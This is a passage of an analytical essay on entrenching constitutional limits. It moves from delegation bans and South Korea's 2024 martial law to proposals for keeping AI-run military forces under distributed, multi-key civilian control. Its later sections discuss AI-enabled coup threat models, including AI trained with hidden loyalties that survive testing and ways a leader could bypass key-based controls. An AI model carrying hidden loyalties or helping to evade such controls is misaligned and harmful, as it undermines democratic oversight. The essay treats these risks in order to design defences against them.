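Most arguments about binding later majorities concern bans on repeal, which take a choice away from every later legislature. A ban on delegation leaves such choices open but requires the legislature to make them itself. For example, a rule that parliament may never let the cabinet set the defence budget alone still allows a later majority to choose any budget, as long as it votes on it, whereas a rule that parliament may never lower the budget does not.

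In 1690, John Locke gave the classic argument for a ban on delegation. He argued that the people lend a legislature the power to make laws, but not the power to make new legislators. In his view, a legislature holds its authority on trust and so can't transfer it, whereas Dicey thought a sovereign could.

Few modern states could manage under a total ban on delegating legislative power, so the usual rule limits how much a legislature may delegate. Article 80(1) of the German Basic Law lets a statute authorize ministers to issue ordinances only if the statute specifies the content, purpose and scope of the power. The Enabling Act of 1933 would not meet any of these three requirements.

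The emergency provisions in Articles 115a to 115l, which West Germany added in 1968, apply the same idea to war. Declaring a state of defence normally requires two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, including a majority of its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Command of the armed forces then passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. If the Bundestag can't meet, its powers go to a Joint Committee of 48 members, not to the cabinet. Two-thirds of the committee are Bundestag members, chosen in proportion to party strength, who may not belong to the government. The committee can't amend the constitution, and nobody may impair the Constitutional Court's work or dissolve the Bundestag. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can end the state of defence at any time.

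Germany has never used these articles, but on paper they address the problem Austria faced in 1933. A government that wants to rule alone gains less by keeping the chamber closed if a smaller, cross-party body takes its place. The Constitutional Court also ruled in 1994 that sending German forces into armed operations abroad generally requires the Bundestag's approval. Because the court based this requirement on the constitution, the Bundestag can't give it up by ordinary statute.

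Courts differ in how strictly they police delegation. The United States Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. It has usually required only that a statute give the executive an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges find it hard to say how much detail is enough, particularly for military matters, where they tend to defer to the other branches. A ban on delegation also does not make a legislature use the powers it keeps.

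A ban on delegation doesn't avoid the paradox either. If an ordinary majority can repeal the ban, it can then delegate. Article 79(3) doesn't protect Article 80(1) itself, so two-thirds of both chambers could loosen it, though probably not so far as to end the separation of powers. The advantage of such a ban is that only a narrow rule needs to be entrenched, which leaves later majorities free to decide almost everything else.

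### Whether unamendable clauses hold

Eternity clauses have become common. Yaniv Roznai, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), found them in about a sixth of the constitutions adopted before 1945 and in more than half of those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

Some courts have enforced such limits against governments, as in the Indian rulings of 1975 and 1980. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he stepped down. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled an amendment that would have allowed headscarves at universities, ruling that it violated the secularism protected by the constitution's eternity clause. In 2016 the same court declined to review the amendment that exposed opposition deputies to trial. Germany's Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3), perhaps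 because the clause deters bad amendments or because few politicians have wanted to pass one.

Governments have also removed unamendable clauses by first replacing the judges. The constitution of Honduras bars presidents from serving again and makes both this ban and the article that entrenches it unamendable. In December 2012 its Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Juan Orlando Hernández led Congress at the time and became president in 2014. In 2015 the new judges held that the ban on re-election could not be applied, and he won another term in 2017. El Salvador's constitution also forbids amending the rule that presidents must alternate. On its first day, in May 2021, the country's new legislature dismissed all the judges of the constitutional chamber. That September their replacements allowed President Nayib Bukele to run again.

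Niger's constitution prohibited amending the presidential term limit, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay beyond his term. Tandja, who had already dissolved parliament, then dissolved the court, held a referendum and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. The clause and the ruling made it clear that he was breaking the law but didn't stop him, much as Article 2 of the German act didn't prevent the abolition of the Reichsrat.

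The broadest evidence covers all presidential term limits, whether or not they can be amended. Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who had reached their limit since 2000 tried to stay in office. Most tried to amend or replace the constitution, or got a court to reinterpret it, and hardly any simply ignored it. Courts seldom stopped them. When attempts failed, it was usually because parties or the public resisted.

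This suggests that unamendable clauses are weak, but the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody can count the amendments that governments never proposed because they expected to lose in court. Countries often adopt these clauses after a dictatorship, so they may face greater dangers than countries without them. The pattern does suggest that a clause works best as a delay, which gives opponents time and a clear breach to organize against. Its protection can also be narrow. In India in April 1976, the court that had limited Gandhi's power to amend the constitution held, by four to one, that people detained under the emergency could not challenge their detention.

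### Binding later majorities

The main objection to all these devices is that they are undemocratic. Thomas Paine and Thomas Jefferson both argued that the dead have no right to rule the living. A majority that entrenches its views claims a power it denies to every later majority. Malan made a version of this argument in 1952, when he said that South Africans would not let appointed judges deny the sovereignty of their elected representatives. But most South Africans could not vote for those representatives, and the clause he attacked protected some of the few non-white people who still could.

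The usual reply is that some rules preserve the choices of later majorities while others fix policy in advance. A later majority cannot decide anything without regular elections, the right to vote and a legislature with the power to make law. Giving away that lawmaking power binds later parliaments far more than a rule against giving it away. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that the principle of freedom could not justify selling oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

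The distinction doesn't justify every eternity clause. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states, though too few states ratified it. The amendment would have fixed a policy, as Portugal's clause on collective ownership did. Other cases are harder, such as Turkey's, where judges considered secularism a condition of democracy while the elected majority saw the dispute as one about a clothing rule. Judges who decide which rules preserve choice can use that power to protect their own preferences, which is a good reason to keep the list of protected rules short.

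Section 7A offered a compromise by letting New South Wales abolish its upper house if the voters agreed. A referendum meets the democratic objection better than a permanent ban, but it protects little if the government controls the conditions of the vote, as Turkey's did in April 2017 under a state of emergency. France's 1946 constitution dealt with part of this problem by prohibiting any revision while foreign forces occupied all or part of the mainland, which would have ruled out the vote at Vichy. The 1958 constitution still prohibits revision while the integrity of French territory is under threat.

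## What changes when the enforcers are machines

An entrenched clause stops a government only if somebody refuses to carry out an order that breaches it. An enabling act also depends on people, because it gives the executive the right to issue decrees, but clerks, police officers and soldiers still have to carry them out. None of the transfers of power described so far changed that.

People have been a better check on open seizures of power than on legal transfers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up within days. In 1933 much of the same civil service worked for Hitler, who had followed legal forms in taking power.

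### South Korea's night of martial law

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state" activity and complained that it had impeached his officials and blocked his budget. Within an hour the martial law commander had banned all political activity, including that of the Assembly.

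South Korea's constitution gives the president no power to suspend the Assembly, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 had to vote for the demand in person. Any member whom the police kept out therefore counted the same as one who voted against it.

The police had closed the gates by about 23:00. Some members climbed the walls, including the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, who broadcast his climb live. Others never got in. Citizens gathered outside and filmed the troops through the night, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

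Special forces flying in by helicopter needed clearance to cross Seoul's restricted airspace. From 22:46, Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because the callers did not clearly explain the purpose of the flight. ICONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* puts the troops' arrival at 23:40, more than an hour after the declaration. After midnight, soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Staff blocked the chamber doors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

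The session opened at 00:48. At 01:02 all 190 members present voted to end martial law, 172 of them from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's party. The troops began to withdraw about ten minutes later. Yoon kept martial law in force until about 04:30, when his cabinet lifted it.

### What the soldiers did

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag the members out. Yoon denied this before the Constitutional Court, as JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reported. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said he himself had ordered *yowon* (agents) brought out, a word close to *uiwon* (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025). The court didn't accept these denials and found that Yoon gave the order to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", in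 the translation published as Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

Kwak told a parliamentary committee that he had stopped the removal because he judged it wrong, and that he had not informed the president (Asia Business Daily).

The case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, is less clear. Asia Business Daily reported that he confirmed to the Constitutional Court that his superior had ordered him between 00:31 and 01:00 to enter the Assembly building and pull the members out. According to ICONnect, he sensed that this was wrong and told his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly's island. Prosecutors have evidence that he first passed the order on. Herald Business reported that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms behind, take batons and remove the people inside, and only told them to stand by around 01:00. In August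 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection and said that his conduct could not count as a refusal (Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). Both accounts may be partly true, since he could have passed on the order and then changed his mind.

### How much the vote achieved

The Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". The motion passed with 190 votes, 39 more than it needed, so it would have failed if soldiers had removed 40 of the members who voted for it. Troops had been in the building for at least a quarter of an hour by the time of the vote, and their commander had orders to remove everyone.

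The delay to the helicopters may have mattered even more. Without it, the special forces could have landed around 23:00, when the police were only just closing the gates and probably few members were inside. The colonel who caused the delay was applying an ordinary rule about flights over the capital, not defying the president, and he gave way at 23:31.

The vote was still necessary. It gave the troops a clear legal reason to leave, and they started leaving more than three hours before President Yoon accepted it. Without the vote, the hesitant troops would have stayed in the building while Yoon repeated his orders or looked for more willing units.

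The rule that counts all members would have made it harder to give power away in Germany in 1933, but in Seoul it made it harder to take power back, because every member the president's police kept out helped him. If martial law had lapsed unless the Assembly approved it, Yoon would have needed a majority inside the building, and his party had only 108 seats.

The security forces did carry out some of Yoon's orders. Soldiers raided the National Election Commission, although some of those sent to its training centre dawdled at rest stops. Officers had earlier flown drones into North Korea, and an appeals court has found that Yoon approved the flights to provoke an attack that would justify martial law. Weeks after the vote, presidential guards obeyed him and blocked investigators who had come to arrest him. Disobedience was most common when obeying meant being filmed stopping elected members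 from voting.

### Trials and reforms

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, values the ruling mainly for its timing, because Korean courts had condemned earlier abuses of emergency power only after the dictatorships responsible had ended.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, according to Kim's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The article also reports the first final ruling in his cases, a seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using the guards to resist arrest. On 4 December 2026 the appeals court in the drone case cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, partly because it interpreted the crime of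 benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the trial court had, as The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*.

The Assembly also amended the Martial Law Act in July 2025. The act now prohibits anyone from obstructing members on their way into the Assembly, and it bars soldiers and police from entering without the Speaker's permission. An officer in Cho's position would now have a clearer rule to rely on.

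Amnesty International argues that forty years of holding officials to account shaped the soldiers' judgment. In 1996 courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, over the 1979 coup and the 1980 killings in Gwangju, so senior officers knew that obedience could end in prison. This is plausible, but the effect of accountability is hard to separate from that of confusion, because many of the soldiers learned where they were going only on the way, and some heard about martial law from the news.

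If the fear of prosecution did influence human enforcers, replacing them with machines would weaken that influence, because only the people who direct a machine can go to prison for what it does. In the United States, those people also face less risk of prison, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

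### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the British research group Forethought, argues that AI could let a leader rule without having to win anyone over. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, so the need for their cooperation spreads power through society. If AI could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems that obey one person.

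The paper describes two further dangers. Someone could build AI with a hidden loyalty that survives testing, and a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into an army's existing machines. But open loyalty to a leader is closest to an enabling act, because it needs no secrecy. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders.

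The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, military planning and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. It also depends on governments putting these systems into their armies and ministries, probably because their rivals are doing so. It doesn't require a single company to lead the field or the country to be a dictatorship already. Nor does it require AI to escape human control, since even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

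A small machine force may be enough to stop a legislature from voting, even though no army is about to replace all its soldiers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, and only about 240 soldiers flew to the Assembly in Seoul. A few hundred machines that broke down doors on command could have prevented the vote there. But they could not have governed the country the next morning, with most of the army, the police and the civil service still human and a general strike likely. Forethought replies that AI could replace strikers too. That would take far more automation than seizing a building, so the danger of a small machine force stopping a vote is nearer than the danger of a ruler who needs no human help.

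Another objection is that machines still need people to program, repair and supply them. But there would be fewer of these people, and many would make their decisions long before a crisis. An engineer on a peacetime contract who programs a machine to give the commander-in-chief's orders top priority has no unlawful order to refuse, whereas Kwak had one when the president phoned him.

Forethought's researchers expect strong pressure to make military AI obey the law, and they don't think such systems would be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that a determined leader would override that pressure. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they propose, although some, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically, would be harder for a leader to remove alone.

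Human soldiers have also carried out many terrible orders. They have usually obeyed after a valid transfer of power, so replacing them with machines might make little difference in the first weeks of an enabling act. It would matter more later, if the government exceeded the terms of the act or gave orders that people would find hard to carry out. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders might even be better than a frightened conscript, and several legal scholars have proposed building one.

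### AI built to follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. These agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who ordered it. The law would place duties directly on the agents, but would not necessarily give them rights.

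Earlier critics of automated law doubted that programmers could turn legal rules into code. Lisa Shay and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2016). They gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's hour-long commute and asked each to write a program to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. A constitution leaves far more room for interpretation than a speed limit does. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that newer AI can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them into code. That solves the translation problem, but two competent readers can still disagree about what a law means.

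A law-following system would probably have refused Yoon's order, because the constitution gave the members a right to vote and protected them from arrest. An enabling act is a harder case because it changes the law. If the German police of 1933 had been machines of this kind, their actions after 23 March would have depended on how their designers had built them to identify valid law.

Machines that relied on the official gazette would have enforced the decrees that brought the German states into line and banned the other parties. They might have refused to enforce later measures, after the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat or after the 1933 Enabling Act's last valid term ran out in 1943, but only if someone outside the government controlled which texts they accepted as law. Otherwise they would have obeyed Hitler's order to go on using the act's powers.

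Designers could tell the system to follow the courts instead, but this works only where courts are independent and willing to rule. Dollfuss disabled Austria's Constitutional Court by decree, and Turkey's declined to review the emergency decrees. Even a good court is slow. South Korea's took four months to rule on a declaration of martial law that lasted six hours, so the system would also need a rule for the time before any judgment. Obeying the government in the meantime could let it finish what it had started, while refusing could let anyone able to raise a legal doubt disarm the state.

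The remaining option is for the system to judge validity for itself, which would make it a constitutional arbiter. In 1933 it would have had to decide whether the exclusion of the Communists, or the invalid votes in the Reichsrat, made the Enabling Act void. In Hungary in July 2026 it would have had to decide whether parliament could end the president's term, and therefore which man was its commander-in-chief. Voters would not have elected the system to settle such questions and could not remove it if it settled them badly.

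A machine enforcer's mistakes would also spread further than an officer's, because thousands of copies of one system would probably all decide the same way. Kwak, Cho and Kim Moon-sang each decided separately, for different reasons and at different times, so no single error of judgment could settle the outcome.

Lawyers disagree about what a person should do when the law permits or requires a grave injustice. In 1946 the German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued that a statute must give way when its injustice becomes intolerable. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1958 that such a statute is still law, but that people may have a moral duty to disobey it. German courts have used Radbruch's view. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of two border guards who had shot a man dead at the Berlin Wall in 1984, although East German law, as officials applied it then, allowed them to fire. A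 machine that only follows the law would have fired under Hart's view, while under Radbruch's it would need a way to identify statutes too unjust to count as law.

Military law offers a compromise between full obedience and full independence. Soldiers in many countries must presume that orders are lawful but must refuse those that are plainly criminal. An AI system held to this standard could refuse to drag members out of a parliament or shoot prisoners, whatever a decree allowed, without having to judge whether the decree was constitutional. It could leave less clear cases to people. This seems safer than either extreme, but it would not stop an enabling act, because most of the orders that follow such an act are routine and few look criminal on their own.

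### American rules in December 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many new systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite or cancel the directive without Congress's approval, but a law of December 2023 requires them to notify Congress of changes within 30 days.

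The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put much of this into statute, including the review process. Most of its text on AI comes from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted. Besides supervision and a means of shutdown, the draft would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

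The draft also contains something close to a law-following requirement. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, systems would have to comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The executive writes the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, and the list omits the constitution and domestic criminal law, which would matter most if a president sent machines against a legislature. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the number of such machines would grow too.

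In July 2026 the House passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It would have failed if two members had changed sides. Both chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the president. POGO (2026) described the bill as almost done, but Congress was still considering changes to it in early December.

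| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who could waive it | Who could repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews | The Pentagon's leaders, without a vote |
| AI rules in the Senate defence bill | Not yet law | Any official to whom the final text gives that power | Congress, by simple majorities and with the president's signature |
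| House defence bill | Passed the House; not yet law | As above | As above |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Congress would approve each weapon's fielding, with a few exceptions | As above |

Statutes would protect these rules better than a directive does, because the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own. But Congress passes a defence bill every year, and each one can repeal what an earlier one enacted. A repeal could take up a few lines in a bill of a thousand pages or more that members feel they have to pass. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on such a bill, but that threshold is a Senate rule, which a simple majority can change. Restoring the rules over a presidential veto would then take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

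A repeal looks unlikely while Democrats control Congress, which they will from January 2027. The executive could still weaken the rules by interpreting them. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, and the draft's list of technical features only partly defines it. Presidents have already avoided the 60-day limit on unauthorized wars by arguing over what counts as "hostilities". A president might similarly argue that one person's approval of an entire operation is enough human judgment for every machine in it. Courts rarely let members of Congress sue over such interpretations. Today, officers ordered to act on one can at least question the order, as Kim Moon-sang did when he asked what the helicopters were for.

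## Designs that could keep a distributed veto from being voted away

Suppose a country gives one electronic key each to its executive, the two chambers of its legislature, its supreme court and a council of regional governments, and its AI forces can operate only when three of the five holders approve. Each chamber decides by majority vote how to use its key. An executive that wants to send machines into the streets must win over two of the other four holders, and any three of those four can stop it.

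During a crisis, the legislature then passes a one-sentence statute that lets the executive exercise the keys of both chambers until order returns. The executive now has three of the five keys. The court and the regions still have theirs, and the law still requires three, but the executive can meet that requirement alone. The statute needed only a simple majority in each chamber and the signature of the executive, who gained from it.

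An executive that controls one of five keys could also reach the threshold by adding keys for loyal agencies, much as South Africa's government added senators in 1955. If the threshold stayed at three keys, the executive would need two new ones. If it stayed at 60 percent of all keys, the executive would need five, which would give it six of ten.

A party that controls the executive and both chambers can already assemble three keys without an enabling act. Requiring four keys would help, because the party would then also need the court or the regions. An enabling act still does harm under one-party control, because members no longer vote on each use of force. Members of Congress who had tolerated the Iran war in March 2026 had turned against it by June. A chamber that had signed away its key could have the same change of mind but would have no key to withhold.

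### What cryptography can enforce

Threshold cryptography lets a group hold a secret key jointly, so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of five friends, any three of whom can recover a secret number. The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while a parabola takes three. To share the number 6, someone picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 6 and gives each friend a different point on it. Three friends can work out the curve and read off the number. Two friends learn nothing, because for every possible number there is a parabola through their two points. (The real scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a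 clock.)

Once three friends have rebuilt the number, any of them can use it alone. More advanced schemes avoid this by having each holder do part of the calculation with their own share, so the complete key never has to exist in one place, as NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains. For AI forces, the calculation would produce a digital signature on an order. Every machine would carry a code for checking signatures and would reject any order without a valid signature. The technique is still maturing, and NIST was still collecting reference designs in 2026. Brandão and colleagues also warn that a threshold doesn't guarantee better security than a single key, partly because the extra components and connections give attackers more targets.

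The mathematics can't stop a statute that orders the chambers' clerks to hand over their shares. It also can't stop whoever controls the machines from replacing the code that checks signatures or buying new machines without it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar problem, in which rival governments jointly control AI chips through a security processor attached to each one. A cheating government could tamper with the devices, corrupt the factory or stockpile chips that lack the processor. The defences Aarne and Petrie propose include placing inspectors from each side at the factory, requiring two processors from rival suppliers to agree before a device works, and testing a random sample of devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from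 a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

The same defences could protect the five keys, though this is an inference from work on chips. The court and the regions would each have their own inspectors, and part of every machine would come from a supplier they had chosen. Machines would also need to reject remote changes to the list of key holders. If technicians had to open every machine, getting around the keys would take weeks and involve many people, whereas a legislature can pass a statute in an afternoon and a remote update takes minutes.

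### Keys that cannot change hands

A simple protection is to bar any institution that holds one veto from controlling another. Republican Rome had a comparable rule for emergencies. The Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but the consul who made the appointment could not appoint himself. Ackerman (2004) argues in *The Emergency Constitution* that this gave consuls every reason to resist the Senate's request unless they really needed a dictator. He counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom broke the six-month limit.

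In the five-key example, such a ban would void the statute. The chambers might still give their keys to a friendly general, so the rule would also have to require each chamber to vote on each operation itself.

France in 1940 suggests how much a ban on transferring the veto would achieve. Laferrière argued that parliament could not pass on its power to revise the constitution, but officials obeyed Pétain anyway. Machines with the original list of keys would have kept rejecting his orders without anyone needing the courage to disobey on the first day. But Pétain also commanded human soldiers, who could have guarded the workshops while technicians altered the machines. A ban on transfer therefore works best while the human forces are still divided or undecided.

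### Expiry and rising majorities

The legislature could instead allow the transfer for 90 days, after which the chambers would regain their vetoes unless they voted to extend it. Constitutions tend to specify how an emergency begins in much more detail than how it ends. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on a law journal's website, calls this an "exit problem". An expiry date solves only part of the problem, because the legislature can keep voting for extensions. Israel has been under a state of emergency since its founding, and Ackerman points out that its parliament can renew the emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

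His own proposal, written after the attacks of September 2001, is a "supermajoritarian escalator" that requires a larger majority for each renewal. Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, reprinted by Acts Online, contains a shorter version.

| Stage | Ackerman's proposal | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Before the legislature must vote | One week if it is sitting, two at most if not | 21 days |
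| First approval | Simple majority, for two or three months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
| Second | 60 percent, for two months | 60 percent of all members, for up to three months |
| Third | 70 percent, for two months | 60 percent again |
| Later | 80 percent | 60 percent again |

Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising steps. Detention without proper evidence does more damage the longer it lasts, and repeated approval makes people treat emergency powers as normal. An executive that will soon need opposition votes has reason to use its powers carefully. Members who supported the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking weak, because they have already voted for it twice.

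The same executive has more reason to hide its abuses. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The court and the regions in the five-key example would need similar access. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the executive's account of the operations they were approving.

Hungary shows what difference the steps might make. In March 2020, 137 of its 199 members of parliament voted for the open-ended emergency act, which would have been enough for Ackerman's first two stages. If the third stage required 70 percent of all members, Orbán would have needed 140 votes, three more than he had, after about five months. If it required 70 percent of votes cast, 137 of the 190 cast would have been 72 percent, and he would not have needed more until the 80 percent stage.

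But Orbán's majority could also have deleted the steps, since two-thirds of the members could amend the constitution. Slovakia once required three-fifths of its parliament to approve an emergency, but a constitutional amendment removed that requirement in 2000. A renewal threshold of 80 percent adds little protection if two-thirds can abolish it. Poland's constitution partly addresses this problem by prohibiting amendments to the constitution and the election laws during an emergency. A ban like Poland's would have stopped Turkey's parliament from changing the constitution in January 2017.

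Vermeule (2006) objects in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that the problem Ackerman identifies rules out his solution. The objection seems strongest for the United States, where Ackerman would put the escalator in an ordinary statute. A Congress too panicked to restrain the president could repeal that statute by simple majority.

South Africa's version depends heavily on who sits in parliament. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than the 240 needed to keep renewing an emergency, and Ackerman warned that it might do so on party-line votes. In 2024 it won only 159, so other parties can now veto renewals under the same rule. Governments can also avoid the rule. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister renewed it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament. Limits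 on AI forces would have to cover any use of the machines, whatever the government calls the crisis.

### An election between two votes

A legislature's vote to give up its key could require confirmation by the next legislature before taking effect. In the five-key example, the chambers would keep their keys until after an election, so the executive would gain nothing from a panic alone.

El Salvador required two successive legislatures to approve a constitutional amendment. The outgoing legislature voted to drop that rule in April 2024, almost three months after voters had elected its successor, so voters had no chance to choose members with the amendment in mind. A better rule would require the first vote several months before the election. Even then, a leader who stays popular, or who controls the police during the campaign, could win both votes.

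Requiring a majority of all elected members, not just those present, would stop a minority from giving away a chamber's powers. The 76 members who attended Austria's National Council in April 1934 could not have done so if the vote had needed a majority of all 165 elected. In Seoul in 2024, however, counting all members made it harder to end martial law. A chamber could count all members when it gives away its veto or approves force, but only those present when it withdraws approval. No country discussed here has tried this. A small group of members could then stop a justified operation, but within a country's own borders that is probably less dangerous than failing to stop an unjustified one.

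### Consent from the other holders

Because the chambers' statute affects the court and the regions by making their keys useless, a fair rule would require their consent. Under a similar rule in the United States Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees.

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimous consent for changes to the rules on AI chips. They also consider letting a set number of governments outvote the rest, but a majority could then write rules aimed at one government. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, suggests requiring fewer signatures for small adjustments than for changes to the whole system. In the five-key example, three holders could approve an operation, but all five would have to approve any change to who holds the keys or how many an operation needs.

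A veto offers little protection if the government has already taken over the body that holds it. Germany's Reichsrat, which represented the states, approved the Enabling Act after national commissioners had taken over several state governments. The constitution would therefore also have to protect the number of judges and how the court and the regions choose their members.

The design would also have to stop the legislature from abolishing the offices that hold keys. But merging two of these offices can be worse than abolishing one. Abolishing the Reichsrat removed a check on Hitler, but merging the presidency with the chancellorship also gave him command of the army. If an operation still needs three keys, destroying some makes it harder to approve, whereas a merger gives one office's key to another. The German case therefore suggests a further rule that the key of an abolished, suspended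 or vacant office counts as a refusal and never passes to another institution.

### Several commanders and suppliers

All of this assumes that the keys control one large force. Forethought proposes dividing the force as well, so that no single person can direct enough machines to carry out a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general would have to work through human subordinates. Or a large group could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of strategy would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

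Forethought also wants several companies to supply the machines, using AI from different developers, in case one developer has built in a secret loyalty. Each machine would have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command.

American policy instead favors AI that respects the chain of command, which ends with the president. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to update its directive to that effect, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

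Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives reasons to think they would still help. Removing some of them would take power from other influential people, who would resist. Safeguards that have few drawbacks are harder to argue against. And many leaders may never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity for one, so it helps to prevent such opportunities.

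The third reason is plausible but hard to test. The first has been partly tested with suppliers. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop limits that kept its model, Claude, from running fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its model out of all military systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The refusal made the dispute public and forced the Pentagon to look for another supplier, but a supplier can't veto anything if the buyer can replace it. To give suppliers real influence, the other key holders would need a say in replacing them.

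### When key holders are missing

Suppose the executive arrests the judges and enough legislators to stop both chambers from voting. Only the executive and the regions can still use their keys. If the machines need three approvals to operate, they stay off, and the arrests gain the executive nothing. If the executive could instead use the machines unless three holders objected, only the regions could object, and the executive could go ahead. A system that stays off by default therefore removes the incentive Dollfuss had to keep Austria's parliament closed.

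An invader could exploit the same default. In most countries four of the five holders would be in the capital, so one missile strike might leave the regions as the only remaining key holder and the army's machines idle.

Ordinary absences matter much less when a rule needs three of the five holders to respond in time rather than all five. If each holder independently had a one in ten chance of being out of reach, the three-holder rule would fail less than 1 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent for the five-holder rule. But an attack on the capital would put several holders out of reach at once, so a low threshold isn't enough.

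It would help if each institution named several deputies in advance, in different cities, and its key could pass only to them. Germany's Joint Committee, which replaces the Bundestag if it can't meet, is a model. The executive must have no part in choosing the other institutions' deputies, because otherwise it could again gain by arresting the key holders.

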